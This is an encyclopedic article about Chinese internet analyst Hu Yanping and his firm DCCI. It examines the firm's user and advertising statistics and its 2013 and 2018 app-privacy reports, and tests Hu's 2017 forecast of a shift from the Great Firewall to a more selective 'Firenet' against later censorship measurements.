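# Hu Yanping: Chinese internet analyst, founder of DCCI and commentator on AI

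## Hu Yanping, DCCI and the measurement of China's internet

Hu Yanping (胡延平) is a Chinese internet analyst and the founder of the Data Center of China Internet (DCCI), a private research firm that measures how people in China use the internet and how much money companies make from them. From about 2008, market researchers, journalists and investors outside China often quoted its figures. Hu and DCCI published reports in 2013 and 2018 on how phone apps handle private data. In 2017, Hu forecast that China would move from blocking whole foreign websites to filtering selected information.

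In March 2017 CGTN, the international channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, interviewed Hu for its coverage ahead of the national legislature's yearly session. The reporter introduced him as DCCI's founder and a senior internet expert who had researched the industry's technology for two decades, according to CCTV's *DCCI President Hu Yanping on China Internet governance* (2017). That would put his start at around 1997. CCTV didn't give DCCI's founding year or name its owner. The firm was operating by 2007 at the latest, because it published the results of a year-long survey of the Chinese internet in January 2008. It still had some standing with state media in 2017, when CCTV relied on it in the same broadcast for a count of China's internet users, 730 million by 2016.

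Hu Yanping can be confused with Hu Yong, a television producer who writes about the internet. Hu Yong joined the editorial board of the magazine *China Internet Weekly* in 1999, according to the China Media Project (2005). Hu Yanping can also be confused with Liu Xingliang, a commentator on the digital economy, because both have DCCI titles. The speaker profile *刘兴亮* lists Liu as head of a "DCCI Internet Research Institute", whose relation to Hu Yanping's firm is unclear.

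### How DCCI and CNNIC counted

A firm can measure what people do online by surveying a sample of them, recruiting a panel whose members let software log the pages they open, or collecting records from websites. But survey respondents misremember their habits, a panel of home and office computers misses internet café use, and website records give a more reliable count of machines than of people.

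DCCI ran its best-known product, the yearly survey Netguide, with the Internet Society of China, an industry body. For Netguide 2008, the two organisations polled more than 300 websites, 270 enterprises and 50,786 people, and held seminars and interviews with industry experts, according to press reports collected by the trend-watching site Designative. (One of those reports put the number of enterprises at about 200.) The survey estimated that there were 48 million online gamers in 2007, forecast 59 million for 2008, and put Chinese users' total spending on the internet in 2007 at 398.8 billion yuan.

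The official statistics came from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which dates its founding to 3 June 1997, when the government approved it as the national centre for running basic internet resources. The state authorities gave it the job of counting users that same year, and from 1998 it published a report every January and July. *中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2007), on CNNIC's twentieth survey, describes the method. CNNIC sampled seven or eight cities or prefectures in each province, always including the provincial capital, and added four random digits to the telephone prefixes in use there. It set the sample at 5,000 people reached through home telephones and 5,000 who had only a mobile phone, plus 2,500 more internet users for the questions about behaviour. The response rate was 38.7%.

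CNNIC took shortcuts too. It reused year-old data on students living on campus instead of calling them, because more than 90% were already online. It left out people with no telephone of any kind, on the grounds that few of them used the internet.

DCCI's sample was about four times as large as CNNIC's, but the more important difference was who they surveyed. CNNIC telephoned people whether or not they used the internet, so it could work out what share of the population was online. DCCI's 50,786 respondents all seem to have been internet users already. *China Online* (2008), a digest of Chinese statistics by the American market researcher eMarketer, labels them that way, as does one of the press reports. A survey of users can show what they do online but not how many of them there are, so DCCI must have had some other input for its national count. Neither eMarketer nor the press reports identified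 it.

### Three counts for 2007

The effect of such choices is clearest in a table of rival user counts that eMarketer compiled in July 2008, in which three of the estimates for 2007 differ greatly.

| Counted by | Users, millions | Date | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCI | 182.0 | "2007", published January 2008 | eMarketer gave no definition |
| CNNIC | 162.0 | June 2007 | Aged 6 or over, online at least once in the past half-year |
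| comScore | 90.3 | April 2007 | Aged 15 or over; no public computers, no phones |

Most of the gap between DCCI's and CNNIC's figures could come from a difference in dates. CNNIC counted 162 million users in June 2007 and 210 million in December, a rise of 8 million a month. At a steady rate, its count would have passed DCCI's 182 million in mid-September. DCCI's figure was 20 million above the official one if it was for the middle of the year but 28 million below if it was for the end, so the table doesn't show whether DCCI counted high or low.

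Definitions mattered much less here. CNNIC had counted only people who spent at least an hour a week online, but its July 2007 report counted anyone who had used the internet in the past half-year. eMarketer's notes still gave the old rule a year later. The June figure would have been 157 million under the old rule, so the change added 5 million, about 3%, while six months of growth added 48 million.

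Differences in definition explain most of the gap between CNNIC's count of internet users and that of comScore, an American firm that measures web traffic. comScore counted 90.3 million users in April 2007, when CNNIC's count would have been roughly 153 million, judging by its growth over that half-year. CNNIC found that 17.7% of users were under 18. Removing all of them, which goes further than comScore's cut-off at 15, still leaves about 126 million, so age alone cannot explain the gap. The other 36 million or more would have to be people who went online only from internet cafés, other public computers or phones, unless one of the two counts was wrong. That number is large but not absurd, since 39.2% of users in CNNIC's June 2008 survey said they went online in internet cafés, though many of them also had access somewhere else.

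The estimates in eMarketer's table are also less independent than they look. The International Telecommunication Union's figure for 2007, 210.0 million, matches CNNIC's December count exactly, and JPMorgan based its estimate of 168.0 million on CNNIC's data. Three of the six estimates for that year therefore appear to derive from one telephone survey. That alone made a private firm with its own fieldwork useful, provided that DCCI's unidentified input did not also come from CNNIC.

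DCCI also forecast 244.0 million internet users for 2008, but CNNIC's official count had already reached 253 million by June of that year. eMarketer's forecast of 216.0 million was further off.

### The advertising forecast for 2008

Online advertising revenue is harder to measure because it can't be counted by telephone. *Statistics from DCCI on China's Online advertising revenue* (March 2008), a post by an investor who blogged about Chinese internet shares, reproduces DCCI's figures: 10 billion yuan in 2006, 12.35 billion in 2007, and projections of 16.19 billion for 2008 and 21.33 billion for 2009.

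Two other firms later estimated the market's value in 2008. CR-Nielsen, a joint venture of the ratings company Nielsen and its Chinese partner ChinaRank, put it at 13.2 billion yuan, up 41.1% on the year before, according to Marbridge Consulting's summary of its report, *CR-Nielsen* (2009). Analysys International, a consulting company, estimated 11.81 billion, up 67.4%, according to Digitimes' *China market*. These growth rates imply 2007 values of about 9.4 billion and 7.1 billion yuan, respectively.

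| Firm | 2007, billion yuan | 2008, billion yuan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCI | 12.35 | 16.19 (forecast) | 31% |
| CR-Nielsen | 9.4 (worked back) | 13.2 | 41.1% |
| Analysys | 7.1 (worked back) | 11.81 | 67.4% |

DCCI's forecast for 2008 was 23% above CR-Nielsen's figure and 37% above Analysys's. Its figure for 2007, a year already over when the blogger copied it, was 32% above CR-Nielsen's and 75% above Analysys's. The gaps were larger for the completed year than for the one DCCI was forecasting, which strongly suggests that the three firms were not counting the same thing.

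DCCI expected growth of 31%, which was lower than both of the later estimates. Had its own market figure of 12.35 billion yuan grown at CR-Nielsen's rate, it would have reached 17.4 billion in 2008, and at Analysys's rate 20.7 billion. DCCI therefore seems to have been too cautious about 2008, although the headline figures suggest the opposite. eMarketer's projection of 37% growth in yuan was also low. The research firm iResearch, whose forecast the blogger compared with DCCI's, expected 62%, close to what Analysys found.

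Analysys added up the revenue of companies that sell online advertising, and its quarterly figures for 2008 include search advertising as well as banners. CR-Nielsen probably measured what advertisers spent, since it broke its total down by their industries, with car makers first at 2.2 billion yuan. It is unclear what DCCI counted.

The blogger suspected that DCCI had included non-advertising revenue. DCCI's total for 2007 was about $1.74 billion. The four big portals (Sina, Sohu, NetEase and Tencent) earned $1.23 billion that year from all their businesses, including games and mobile services, which is 71% of DCCI's total. In the statistics, the same four had about 75% of brand advertising. The similar percentages look suspicious but could be a coincidence. The blogger also did not mention that the online games market alone was larger than DCCI's entire advertising figure. By Netguide's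 own figures, that market grew 57% in 2007 from 9.36 billion yuan, which makes it about 14.7 billion. DCCI therefore cannot have counted everything that Chinese internet companies earned. It may have counted all the income of some of them, or valued advertisements at list prices before discounts.

Very broad categories were common in Netguide. It put internet consumption at 398.8 billion yuan, nearly fourteen times eMarketer's figure of 28.7 billion for online retail sales to consumers in the same year, which included travel bookings and event tickets. Most reports quoted DCCI's totals without the definitions needed to interpret them.

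### From news to social networks

DCCI's figures on behaviour spread more widely than its market totals. The most striking showed a change in habits between 2008 and 2010. News fell from 49% to 13%, while social networks rose to 41% and took first place. Online video rose from 8% to 23%, and search and e-commerce hardly changed.

These are percentages of time. The Next Web's *Chinese now spend 41% of their time online on social networks* (2011) presented them as shares of all the time Chinese users spent online, but the chart it described compared only video, search, news, social networks and e-commerce, so it must have left out e-mail, instant messaging and games. If the five uses add up to 100%, search and e-commerce together had about 23% in 2010, and social networks must have started at around 20% in 2008.

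That omission is large. In Netguide 2008, e-mail, instant messaging and games together made up 26% of the answers when DCCI asked about online activities. If they took up a similar share of people's time in 2010, the 41% for social networks would fall to about 30% of time online. This is only a rough guide to how much the headline could overstate social networks' share, because the two datasets measure different things.

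In Netguide's 2007 results, news and information led with 38.8%, followed by e-mail with 11.0% and reading blogs with 9.2%. The table's thirty lines add up to 99.7%, as happens when each person gives a single answer, presumably his or her main activity. Search engines got only 2.4%, though comScore measured Baidu alone as reaching nearly 60% of the audience it tracked that year. eMarketer was therefore wrong to treat the percentages as the shares of users who did each thing at all. The 38.8% for news in 2007 and the 49% in 2008 do not form a series, so they are not evidence of a rise.

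News fell from 49% to 13% within one set of categories, a drop far too large for a missing category to explain, provided DCCI sorted websites the same way in all three years. It may not have done so. Netguide 2008 listed blogs, forums and chat rooms separately. If DCCI later grouped these under "social networks", or moved portals' blog pages out of "news", the relabelling would have created part of the trend.

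### The Sina white paper

In September 2010 the internet company Sina, which ran China's largest microblog service, published a white paper on the first year of microblogging in the country. The paper drew on DCCI's data. Among people who used microblogs or planned to, 69.7% preferred Sina's, according to Marbridge Consulting's *Sina, DCCI Release China Microblog Statistics* (2010), a summary of a newspaper report. Among microblog users, 60.9% said they used Sina's service, and 50.5% used it daily.

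The white paper also contained traffic figures, and these allow a check on how Sina presented its case.

| | March 2010 | June 2010 | Sina's share, March | Sina's share, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visitors, all microblogs | 54.52 million | 103.07 million | 46% | 43% |
| Monthly visits | 153.64 million | 417.4 million | 47% | 51% |
| Hours of browsing | 7.61 million | 30.36 million | 65% | 69% |

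Sina was clearly ahead on every measure. But the newspaper report gave its share of visitors "at its peak", 46.12%, and by June that share had fallen to 43%. Its rivals were gaining new users faster, although Sina's own users were returning more often and staying longer. The preference figure can also mislead, because it excludes people who neither used a microblog nor intended to.

The hours of browsing are also hard to reconcile with DCCI's 41% for social networks. The 103 million visitors spent 30.36 million hours browsing in June, or about 18 minutes each. CNNIC's 253 million users of 2008, at the 16.2 hours a week they reported, would have spent more than 4 billion hours online every week. Microblogs can therefore have taken only a small fraction of 1% of online time in mid-2010. Either other social sites account for nearly all of the 41%, or DCCI measured time in two incompatible ways.

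DCCI was more careful with its forecasts in the same paper, where it distinguished accounts from users. It expected 460 million registered microblog accounts by 2013 but only 253 million users, because many people would open more than one account.

Marbridge's summary contains nothing about a fee or commission for the paper. Sina released it, had an interest in the result, and almost certainly supplied some of the data, such as the count of more than 90 million messages posted in July 2010. Research firms commonly do such work for a client, and DCCI may have done so here, but it may equally have supplied figures it had already collected for its own purposes. The traffic numbers are detailed enough for a rival with its own measurements to challenge. The 69.7% figure is weaker evidence because it depends on whom DCCI asked and how it worded the question, and Marbridge's summary gives neither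 the sample size nor the wording.

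## DCCI's reports on app privacy, 2013 and 2018

In March 2013 DCCI published a report on how the 1,400 most downloaded Android apps in China handled private data. It found that 66.9% of them had access to such data and that 34.5% infringed on their users' privacy. DCCI defined "infringing use" as access for purposes other than an app's core function, according to Marbridge Consulting's *35% of China's Android Apps Steal User Information* (2013). Under that definition, a torch app that reads the call log would be infringing.

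This definition doesn't depend on consent. An app could tell users that it reads their contacts for advertising and still infringe, while an app that secretly collected their location could pass if it needed the location to work. The definition also requires a decision about what an app's core function is, which is easy for a torch app but harder for a social network, where finding people nearby may be a side feature or the main purpose. In *Users losing privacy on smartphone apps*, Xu (2013) reported for China Daily that social networking and learning apps often tracked location, and that camera and business apps read contacts. Neither Xu nor Marbridge explained who decided what counted as a core function, or by what rules.

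DCCI did the testing with the makers of six security apps, including the Chinese internet companies Tencent and Qihoo 360 and the American firm TrustGo. A tester can read the list of permissions that an app declares, search its code for instructions that fetch the data, or run the app and watch what it does. These methods can produce very different results, and it is unclear from the press reports which one DCCI and its partners used. Marbridge wrote that the infringing apps were "accessing and recording" data, which suggests that somebody examined what the apps did. Xu, however, described the location figure as the share of apps that "had permission" to track users, so DCCI may have used more than one method.

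### Working through the 2013 figures

The two main percentages come to about 937 apps that had access to private data and 483 that infringed. DCCI therefore judged that roughly half of the apps with access went beyond what they needed.

The rates were higher among apps with access to particular kinds of data. DCCI found infringement in 73.1% of the apps that could read call records, 61.1% of those that could read text messages and 60.5% of those that could read the phone's number. Since only 483 of the 1,400 apps infringed at all, at most about 660 can have had access to call records.

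Xu put the share of apps with permission to track location at 53.1%, or about 743 apps. Catherine Shu's *Nearly 35% Of Android Apps In China Secretly Steal User Data* (2013), written for the technology site TechCrunch, gives the share as "more than half" and adds that 13.2% of apps tracked location although it was unrelated to their purpose. If that is a share of the whole sample, it makes 185 apps, a quarter of those with location access. At least 298 of the 483 infringing apps must then have infringed through some other kind of data. So although location was the most common kind of access, it can't have been the main source of infringement.

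The American magazine Complex gave the location figure as 51% instead of 53.1%, a difference of about 29 apps. Complex took its story from the business news site Quartz, and the discrepancy may come from a copying error or a different line in DCCI's results. Complex also claimed that most of these apps had no reason to track location, which is a worse mistake because it contradicts the 13.2% figure.

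### Permission, use and misuse

An Android app has to declare the permissions it may use, such as access to contacts or the camera. Many apps never use some of them. The American shopping apps studied in *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) declared 20 permissions on average and used about seven.

An app may request a permission it has no visible need for and never collect data through it. *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* covers 42 Android apps. Sixteen of them asked for location, but only five had a clear reason to. The researchers found no evidence that any app collected data through a permission it didn't seem to need. An unneeded permission is still a risk because a later version of the app could start using it, but counting permissions alone will overstate misuse.

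Most of the press ignored these distinctions. Xu wrote that 66.9% of apps were "capturing" private data, where Marbridge used only the word "access". Shu's headline described the apps as "secretly" stealing, and Marbridge's headline also used "steal". FileHippo News' *35% Of Google Android Apps Steal User Data In China* also attributed the apps to Google. It described the 34.5% as apps gathering information that their policies did not disclose, a different test from DCCI's.

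The word "steal" would fit malicious software better. In the first quarter of 2013, a research institute under CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, found malicious code in 2,221 of 173,586 randomly chosen apps, or 1.3%, according to USITO's *NINIS Publishes 2013 Q1 Report on China Mobile's Internet App Security*. DCCI's infringement rate was about 27 times as high. The samples differ, but most of that gap surely comes from what each study counted. A free app that sends phone numbers to an advertiser would infringe under DCCI's definition, even if it contained nothing a virus scanner would flag.

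### Rovnick's suspicion

Naomi Rovnick of Quartz suspected a political motive behind the report. According to Complex, she thought Hu was closer to Beijing than most people realised, and that the findings might help the government to "unleash unfavorable regulations on Google or Android that will benefit Chinese companies". Complex gave no details of Hu's ties and included no reply from him or DCCI. DCCI had run Netguide with the Internet Society of China, but a public partnership with an industry body is poor evidence of hidden government ties.

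The suspicion rests mainly on a government white paper on the mobile internet. The paper came from the research branch of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), as eWeek's *China Is the Latest to Be Unhappy About Android's Huge Success* (2013) reported, though Complex attributed it to the ministry of finance. Android had 86.4% of the Chinese market at the end of 2012, and Chinese operating systems ran on less than 1% of new phones. The ministry accused Google of releasing source code late and of using commercial agreements to restrict phone makers, according to Marbridge Consulting's *MIIT* (2013). Rovnick expected the government to act, as did SiliconANGLE's *Is China Planning To Act Over Google's Android Dominance?* (2013), which predicted that any measures would almost certainly favour Chinese companies.

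The timing fits her theory. News of the white paper appeared on 5 March, and DCCI's findings were in the press by 14 March. The next day, the state broadcaster CCTV ran a segment on Android apps and privacy in its annual consumer rights show, and the host told viewers that laws on the mobile internet were already on the way, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. But the show airs every 15 March, so anyone with a consumer study has a good reason to publish that week. CCTV had also covered the subject before the white paper, accusing Chinese advertising companies and software developers in November 2012 of planting tracking code on phones, according to Marbridge Consulting's *CCTV* (2012).

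The report's content fits less well with the ministry's complaint that Google had too much control over Android. According to Xu, DCCI said that Apple's system had the same problem. The newspaper National Business Daily blamed mobile advertising companies, which paid small developers to build data-collecting code into their apps. Shu took DCCI's findings as a sign that Google had too little control over Android in China, where many phones carried a modified version without Google's services. Still, an official who wanted to act against Android could have argued that Google had either too much control or too little.

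The first rule that followed also did not go as far as Rovnick had feared. From November 2013, MIIT barred phone makers from preinstalling apps that collected personal information without notice and consent. The rule applied to every manufacturer that needed a network licence and did not single out Google. MIIT dropped a draft provision that would have covered apps provided by other means.

Complex then suggested that the findings might not be true, but that doesn't follow from Rovnick's argument, because a politically useful number can still be correct. The more obvious conflict of interest was commercial, because DCCI's six partners made security apps and worried phone owners install them. An article on Alibaba Cloud's website about CCTV's show named security companies as the direct beneficiaries.

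### What other tests found

Later studies give some idea of whether DCCI's 34.5% was plausible. In 2018 the China Consumers Association, a government-approved watchdog, reviewed the user terms and privacy policies of 100 apps, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's mobile apps collect too much data, says consumer body*. The association thought excessive data collection was especially severe among smaller providers. If that was already true in 2013, DCCI's result would have been too low for the market as a whole, because it chose the most downloaded apps. In 2019 CNCERT analysed more than 1,000 of the most downloaded apps, according to *Data-Hungry Apps Show Scale of China's Privacy Problem, Report Says* (Walsh, 2019). In *App 违规收集个人信息风险分析报告* (2022), the security company QiAnXin looked for apps that collected personal information without telling the user.

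| Study | Apps | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCI, 2013 | 1,400 most downloaded, Android | Access beyond the core function | 34.5% |
| China Consumers Association, 2018 | 100, Android and Apple | Suspected of collecting too much | 91% |
| CNCERT, 2019 | Over 1,000 most downloaded | Demanding call logs without need | Over 30% |
| QiAnXin, 2022 | Newly active apps | Collecting data without notice | 21.3% |

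CNCERT's test is the closest to DCCI's, since CNCERT also checked whether an app needed the data. It found a rate of more than 30% for call logs alone, so DCCI's 2013 rate of about a third for all kinds of data doesn't look inflated. QiAnXin's figure is lower, but it counted only collection that users weren't told about, and DCCI's definition doesn't have that condition. QiAnXin also traced more than 80% of the violations to code that developers had taken from other companies, or to the developers' failure to declare what that code collected. That agrees with what National Business Daily had written about advertising code nine years earlier.

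This makes it hard to dismiss the report as invented to use against Google, though it does not confirm the exact figure of 34.5%.

### The 2018 report with Tencent

In August 2018 DCCI and Tencent's research arm published a report on privacy and fraud in the first half of that year. They found that 99.9% of Android apps and 93.8% of iOS apps requested access to private information, according to CGTN's *Over 90 percent of cellphone apps request access to private information* (2018). The rate was 89.9% for camera access and 86.2% for microphone access. Hu told reporters that protecting users' privacy was "an enduring task".

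Kekenet's *报告显示 超九成手机APP在获取用户隐私信息* (2018), a bilingual news item for learners of English, gives more of the results. Hu said that the share of apps asking for location had risen from 89.3% to 95.9% in a year, and the share asking for contacts from 43.7% to 61.2%. The item also conflates getting permission to access information with getting the information. Its first Chinese sentence refers to apps obtaining permission to access private information, but the next omits "permission" and refers to 99.9% of Android apps obtaining the information itself.

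The 99.9% reported in 2018 is not directly comparable with the 66.9% reported in 2013, because the earlier figure measured access and the later one measured requests, which a user can refuse. The 2018 report also covered the camera and microphone, which press accounts of the 2013 report do not mention, and counting more permissions includes more apps. Neither CGTN nor Kekenet gave the size of the 2018 sample or said how DCCI and Tencent chose it. More importantly, they reported no infringement rate to compare with the 34.5% from 2013. Since practically every app requests something private, the share that does so can't show which developers ask for more than they need.

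Comparisons within the 2018 series are safer, but the increases are still oddly large. The iOS figure rose from 69.3% to 93.8% in a year, and the share of games with access rose from 43.1% to 88.9% in half a year. The games figure probably refers to iOS, because the Android total could hardly have reached 99.9% if 11% of Android games had requested no access. Developers may have changed their apps that fast, but a change in the sample or in the list of permissions could produce the same increases.

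There is independent evidence that permission requests on Android increased. Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, compared more than 300,000 installation files of Chinese Android apps from before and after January 2017, when new rules made it harder to reach banned foreign apps. Permitted apps in the categories that lost foreign competitors, such as chat and news, then requested significantly more permissions than apps in unaffected categories such as banking. Wang found no sign that they had added functions to match, and attributed the rise to efforts to hold users' attention and earn money from it. The study does not confirm the size of the increase DCCI reported, and it did not cover iOS.

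### Tencent's interest

As with the Sina white paper, DCCI's partner in 2018 had a stake in the findings. The partner was Tencent, which owns the messaging services QQ and WeChat. Exodus Privacy's *QQ* (2017) found 91 permissions in one version of QQ, whereas CNCERT found an average of 25 among popular apps in 2019. Many of the 91 may be harmless, and a messaging service has good reasons to use the camera, microphone and contacts. Still, Tencent had little to gain from a ranking of apps by the permissions they requested. Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018) also placed Tencent among the lowest scorers on privacy, although the company had disclosed more about WeChat than in earlier years.

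A finding that nearly every app requests private data is convenient for Tencent, because it makes the company's own apps look normal. The advice CGTN reported was also mild. Users were told to download apps from verified sources and be careful about what they allowed, and Tencent's Huang Xiaolin called on internet companies to discipline themselves. Zhou Ye, a researcher at Tencent's rival 360, was blunter, saying many apps were still suspected of abusing their permissions despite the new laws.

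Tencent probably didn't need to distort any numbers, because publishing request rates rather than infringement rates would have protected it well enough. DCCI knew how to produce infringement rates, since it had published them in 2013 with Tencent as one of its testers. The host of the 2018 press conference illustrated the problem with a music app that asks for the camera. That December the Internet Society of China named 14 apps that sought too much data, including Tencent's QQ Music, for its requests concerning text messages, according to Caixin Global (2018).

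## Hu's 2017 forecast about China's internet controls

When CGTN interviewed Hu in March 2017, the Chinese authorities were running a 14-month campaign against providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to reach blocked sites such as Facebook and Twitter. A new regulation required VPN services to get government approval. Blocking was also increasing. *Key Barriers to Digital Trade*, a list by the US trade representative's office, included 11 of the world's 25 most popular websites as blocked in China in 2017. The number was eight a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post, though some of the rise could reflect changes in which sites made the top 25.

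The interview exists in two versions, which present Hu's words differently. CCTV's published transcript quotes him directly only twice, once on the need for control and once on the Firenet, and paraphrases his views on Chinese technology and global governance. *China's Internet control* (Han, 2017), the reporter's own article, puts those two paraphrases in quotation marks as photo captions. They probably reflect what Hu meant, but the wording may be Han's.

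### Hu's argument

Hu started from the idea that the internet is an ecosystem and needs governance. He said China had concentrated on developing it for 20 years, while regulation played "a supplementary role". He argued that the internet now needed "adequate control", because security would help it grow healthily.

Hu's account of the history is fair on online business but not on what people could read. *長城在我家門前* (2006), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, described a government that generally supported e-commerce and invested heavily in networks, but increased its control throughout the internet's first ten years. Li Yonggang (2008), in *國家防火牆*, traced the Firewall to the same conflict between the state's wish to keep up with the technology and its wish to avoid the political noise that came with it. By 2016 the controls could hardly be called supplementary. Laskai,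 in *Nailing Jello to a Wall*, wrote that no part of the Chinese internet was free of control, and that even café wifi required a phone number linked to the user's ID.

Hu then said that China's main achievements were in applications such as e-commerce and communication services, and that it lacked some of the technology needed for innovation and security. He didn't name the missing technology in either version of the interview, so the claim is hard to test. He wasn't dissenting by saying this, since a study group at China's internet regulator also assumed that the country had further to go. Later in 2017 the group wrote about how to turn China from a cyber power into a cyber superpower, according to New America's *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*.

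Finally, Hu said that no single country should govern the global internet. This was also close to official policy. On 1 March, the day before Han's article appeared, the Chinese government published its *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017), whose basic principles include sovereignty and shared governance.

### CGTN's claim about domain name servers

Next to Hu's remark on global governance, CGTN told viewers that the US "now controls all of the world's Domain Name Servers", which translate names such as nytimes.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Neither version attributes this claim to Hu.

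It was wrong. The US government had given up its oversight of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, in October 2016, five months before the broadcast. Even before then, the US government's role concerned the central list of top-level domains, such as .com and .cn, and it did not run every server that answers a query. Batke and Edelson explain in *Network-Level Censorship* that a person in Shanghai normally sends the query to a nearby machine. If the site is on China's blocklist, the Chinese government interferes by using equipment near the border to send back a false address before the real answer can arrive from abroad.

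A weaker version of CGTN's claim has some support. According to a text on internet sovereignty from the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Firewall, argued that other countries' networks still depended on the US because of how the top of the system was organised. ICANN is still based in California. But depending on an American organisation is very different from the US controlling all the servers.

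### Governance or censorship

CGTN also gave Beijing's position that it "manages rather than censors" the internet, in accordance with the law. China's internet regulator had similarly defended the Firewall in 2016, saying that blocking protected national security and did not discriminate against foreign companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Great Firewall of web censorship not a trade barrier*.

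Critics reject this vocabulary. In a 2016 submission, the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC) said the controls were meant to ensure "correct and unified thinking" online. Testimony in May 2017 to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described the Firewall as a system of censorship and surveillance. In *The Future of the Locknet*, Batke and Edelson argue that "internet security" in Chinese official usage covers controlling content as well as protecting data. On that reading, Hu's sentence about security helping growth combines two policies, data protection and content control, that need separate justifications.

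"Governance" is a poor description of China's internet controls because nobody outside the system can read its blocklist or appeal against it. Every government restricts some material online, so whether the word fits depends more on whether the rules are public and open to challenge. In *China*, part of its 2025 survey of internet freedom, Freedom House gives the country 0 out of 4 for the transparency and proportionality of its restrictions and for independent appeals. Freedom House is an American advocacy group and its scores are judgements, but Beijing does not openly discuss how it blocks sites.

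In the remarks used by the state broadcaster CGTN, Hu did not deny that China censored the internet. He mildly criticized the Firewall, saying that it was "blocking completely" and should not be built "higher and higher".

### What the forecast meant

Hu said that "in five or ten years", or between March 2022 and March 2027, technology would help turn the Firewall into a Firenet, which would filter information accurately and leave normal traffic alone. CCTV's introduction changed the meaning slightly by reporting that the Firewall "should" gradually give way to a Firenet. Hu mostly predicted the change in his quoted words, though he clearly wanted it too. It is unclear whether he has since revised the forecast.

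Hu gave no numbers, so any test of his forecast needs some interpretation. It would have come true if China had unblocked many of the foreign sites it blocked entirely, filtered particular pages or posts instead, and stopped blocking harmless sites by mistake. A reader in Beijing could then open a foreign newspaper's site and find only some articles missing.

Years earlier, Lokman Tsui, then a doctoral student, had argued that the wall metaphor created blind spots in how people understood Chinese censorship, according to CircleID's *Chinese Internet Research Conference*. His objection also applies to Hu's contrast, because the Firewall has always let most foreign sites through and Chinese platforms were already deleting individual posts. Hu's forecast is therefore right only if selective censorship has replaced the blocking of whole sites by 2026, rather than existing alongside it.

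### What the Firewall blocks

The most detailed recent measurements come from Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*. They rented servers inside and outside China and sent messages between them that imitated the start of an encrypted visit to a website, including the site's name. They prevented the servers from sending packets that would break off the connection, so a device along the route must have forged any that arrived.

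In July 2024 the Firewall blocked about 479 of the 10,000 most popular domains, or 4.8%, including google.com, youtube.com, nyt.com and docker.com, the site of a widely used tool for software developers. In a larger test from December 2023 to March 2025, with a seven-month gap, it blocked 741,542 of 227 million domains at least once, or 0.3%. Popular sites, which people are most likely to want, were blocked at about fifteen times that rate, which weakens any defence of Hu based on the more than 99% of domains that were open.

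Wu and colleagues also worked out how the blocking rules were written by adding meaningless letters before and after each blocked name and recording which variants still triggered a block. About 85% of the rules covered a domain and all its subdomains, and another 9% covered one exact name. Among the million most popular domains, more than half of those the Firewall ever blocked stayed blocked on all 256 days of measurement.

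Encryption explains much of this. On an unencrypted site, the Firewall can read a page's full address, so it can block one article about the banned spiritual group Falun Gong and leave the rest of the site open. It once inspected page text too, but the authorities have apparently stopped that. Encryption hides both the text and the page's address, and most of the web adopted it during the 2010s. According to Batke and Edelson, China at first let encrypted traffic through. By 2019 it had installed equipment that read the site's name, the one useful item still visible. Because this equipment could read only the name, it had to block the whole site or none of it.

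Technology therefore pushed the Firewall in the opposite direction from the one Hu expected, and in one respect the Firewall was less like a net after his forecast than before it. When engineers found a way to hide the site's name as well, China began blocking every connection that used the method in mid-2020, whatever its destination.

### More accurate, but not smaller

The best evidence for Hu's forecast is that the Firewall stopped blocking many harmless sites by mistake. It used to block any name ending in "torproject.org", the address of a privacy tool, and so also blocked mentorproject.org, an unrelated site. Loose rules like this made more than 41,000 harmless sites unreachable. Hoang and Feamster (2024), in *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus*, found that the authorities had since fixed the problem. Their data run from February 2022 to September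 2023, at the start of the period Hu's forecast covers.

The repair does not seem to have reached every filter, since about 5% of the rules that Wu and colleagues inferred for encrypted traffic were still loose enough to match unrelated names. Correcting a rule also only makes the Firewall better at choosing which whole sites to block, which is the smaller part of what Hu forecast.

There is no sign that the blocklist has shrunk.

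| Measured by | Period | Traffic | Domains tested | Domains blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and Feamster | Feb 2022 – Sept 2023 | Unencrypted | 1.02 billion | 943,000 |
| Hoang and Feamster | Feb 2022 – Sept 2023 | Encrypted | 1.02 billion | 55,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | Dec 2023 – March 2025 | Encrypted | 227 million | 741,542 |

For encrypted traffic, the later figure is more than thirteen times the earlier one, although Wu and colleagues tested fewer domains. Part of the gap may come from method, because Hoang and Feamster tested mainly from outside China and some blocks work only on connections that start inside. This difference can't explain most of the gap, since they found only about 1,000 such domains, and 68 of the 479 names blocked in the July 2024 test were of this kind. The filter's list may well have grown a great deal after 2023, but two studies with different test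 lists can't prove it. Neither study has a 2017 measurement made with the same method, so the change since Hu's interview is unknown.

In August 2023, users in Henan, China's third most populous province, began reporting blocks beyond the national ones. Wu and colleagues traced these to a second firewall inside the province. It blocked 4.2 million domains at one time or another, more than five times the national total. On some days in early 2024 it blocked all 5,334 of the tested names ending in .com.au, a common ending for Australian businesses. It also blocked the websites of American states, such as texas.gov, so its filtering was far from accurate. But half of the provincial blocks lasted three weeks or less, and after early March 2025 Henan's list was no longer much larger than the national one. The researchers found no similar system in the six other places they tested.

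Evidence from 2026 is less precise but agrees with this. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's survey of the year to May 2026, still places China among the world's worst environments for internet freedom. Freedom House's 2025 survey gave China 0 out of 6 on blocking and filtering. That score can't fall any further, so it can't show whether blocking got worse, but a real move to a Firenet should have raised it. In November 2026 the Indian news agency IANS relayed a report (*Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students*, 2026) that universities in several provinces had made students attend security meetings and sign pledges not to use VPNs to reach blocked foreign sites. Universities would have little reason to require this if the sites had reopened.

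### The net inside the wall

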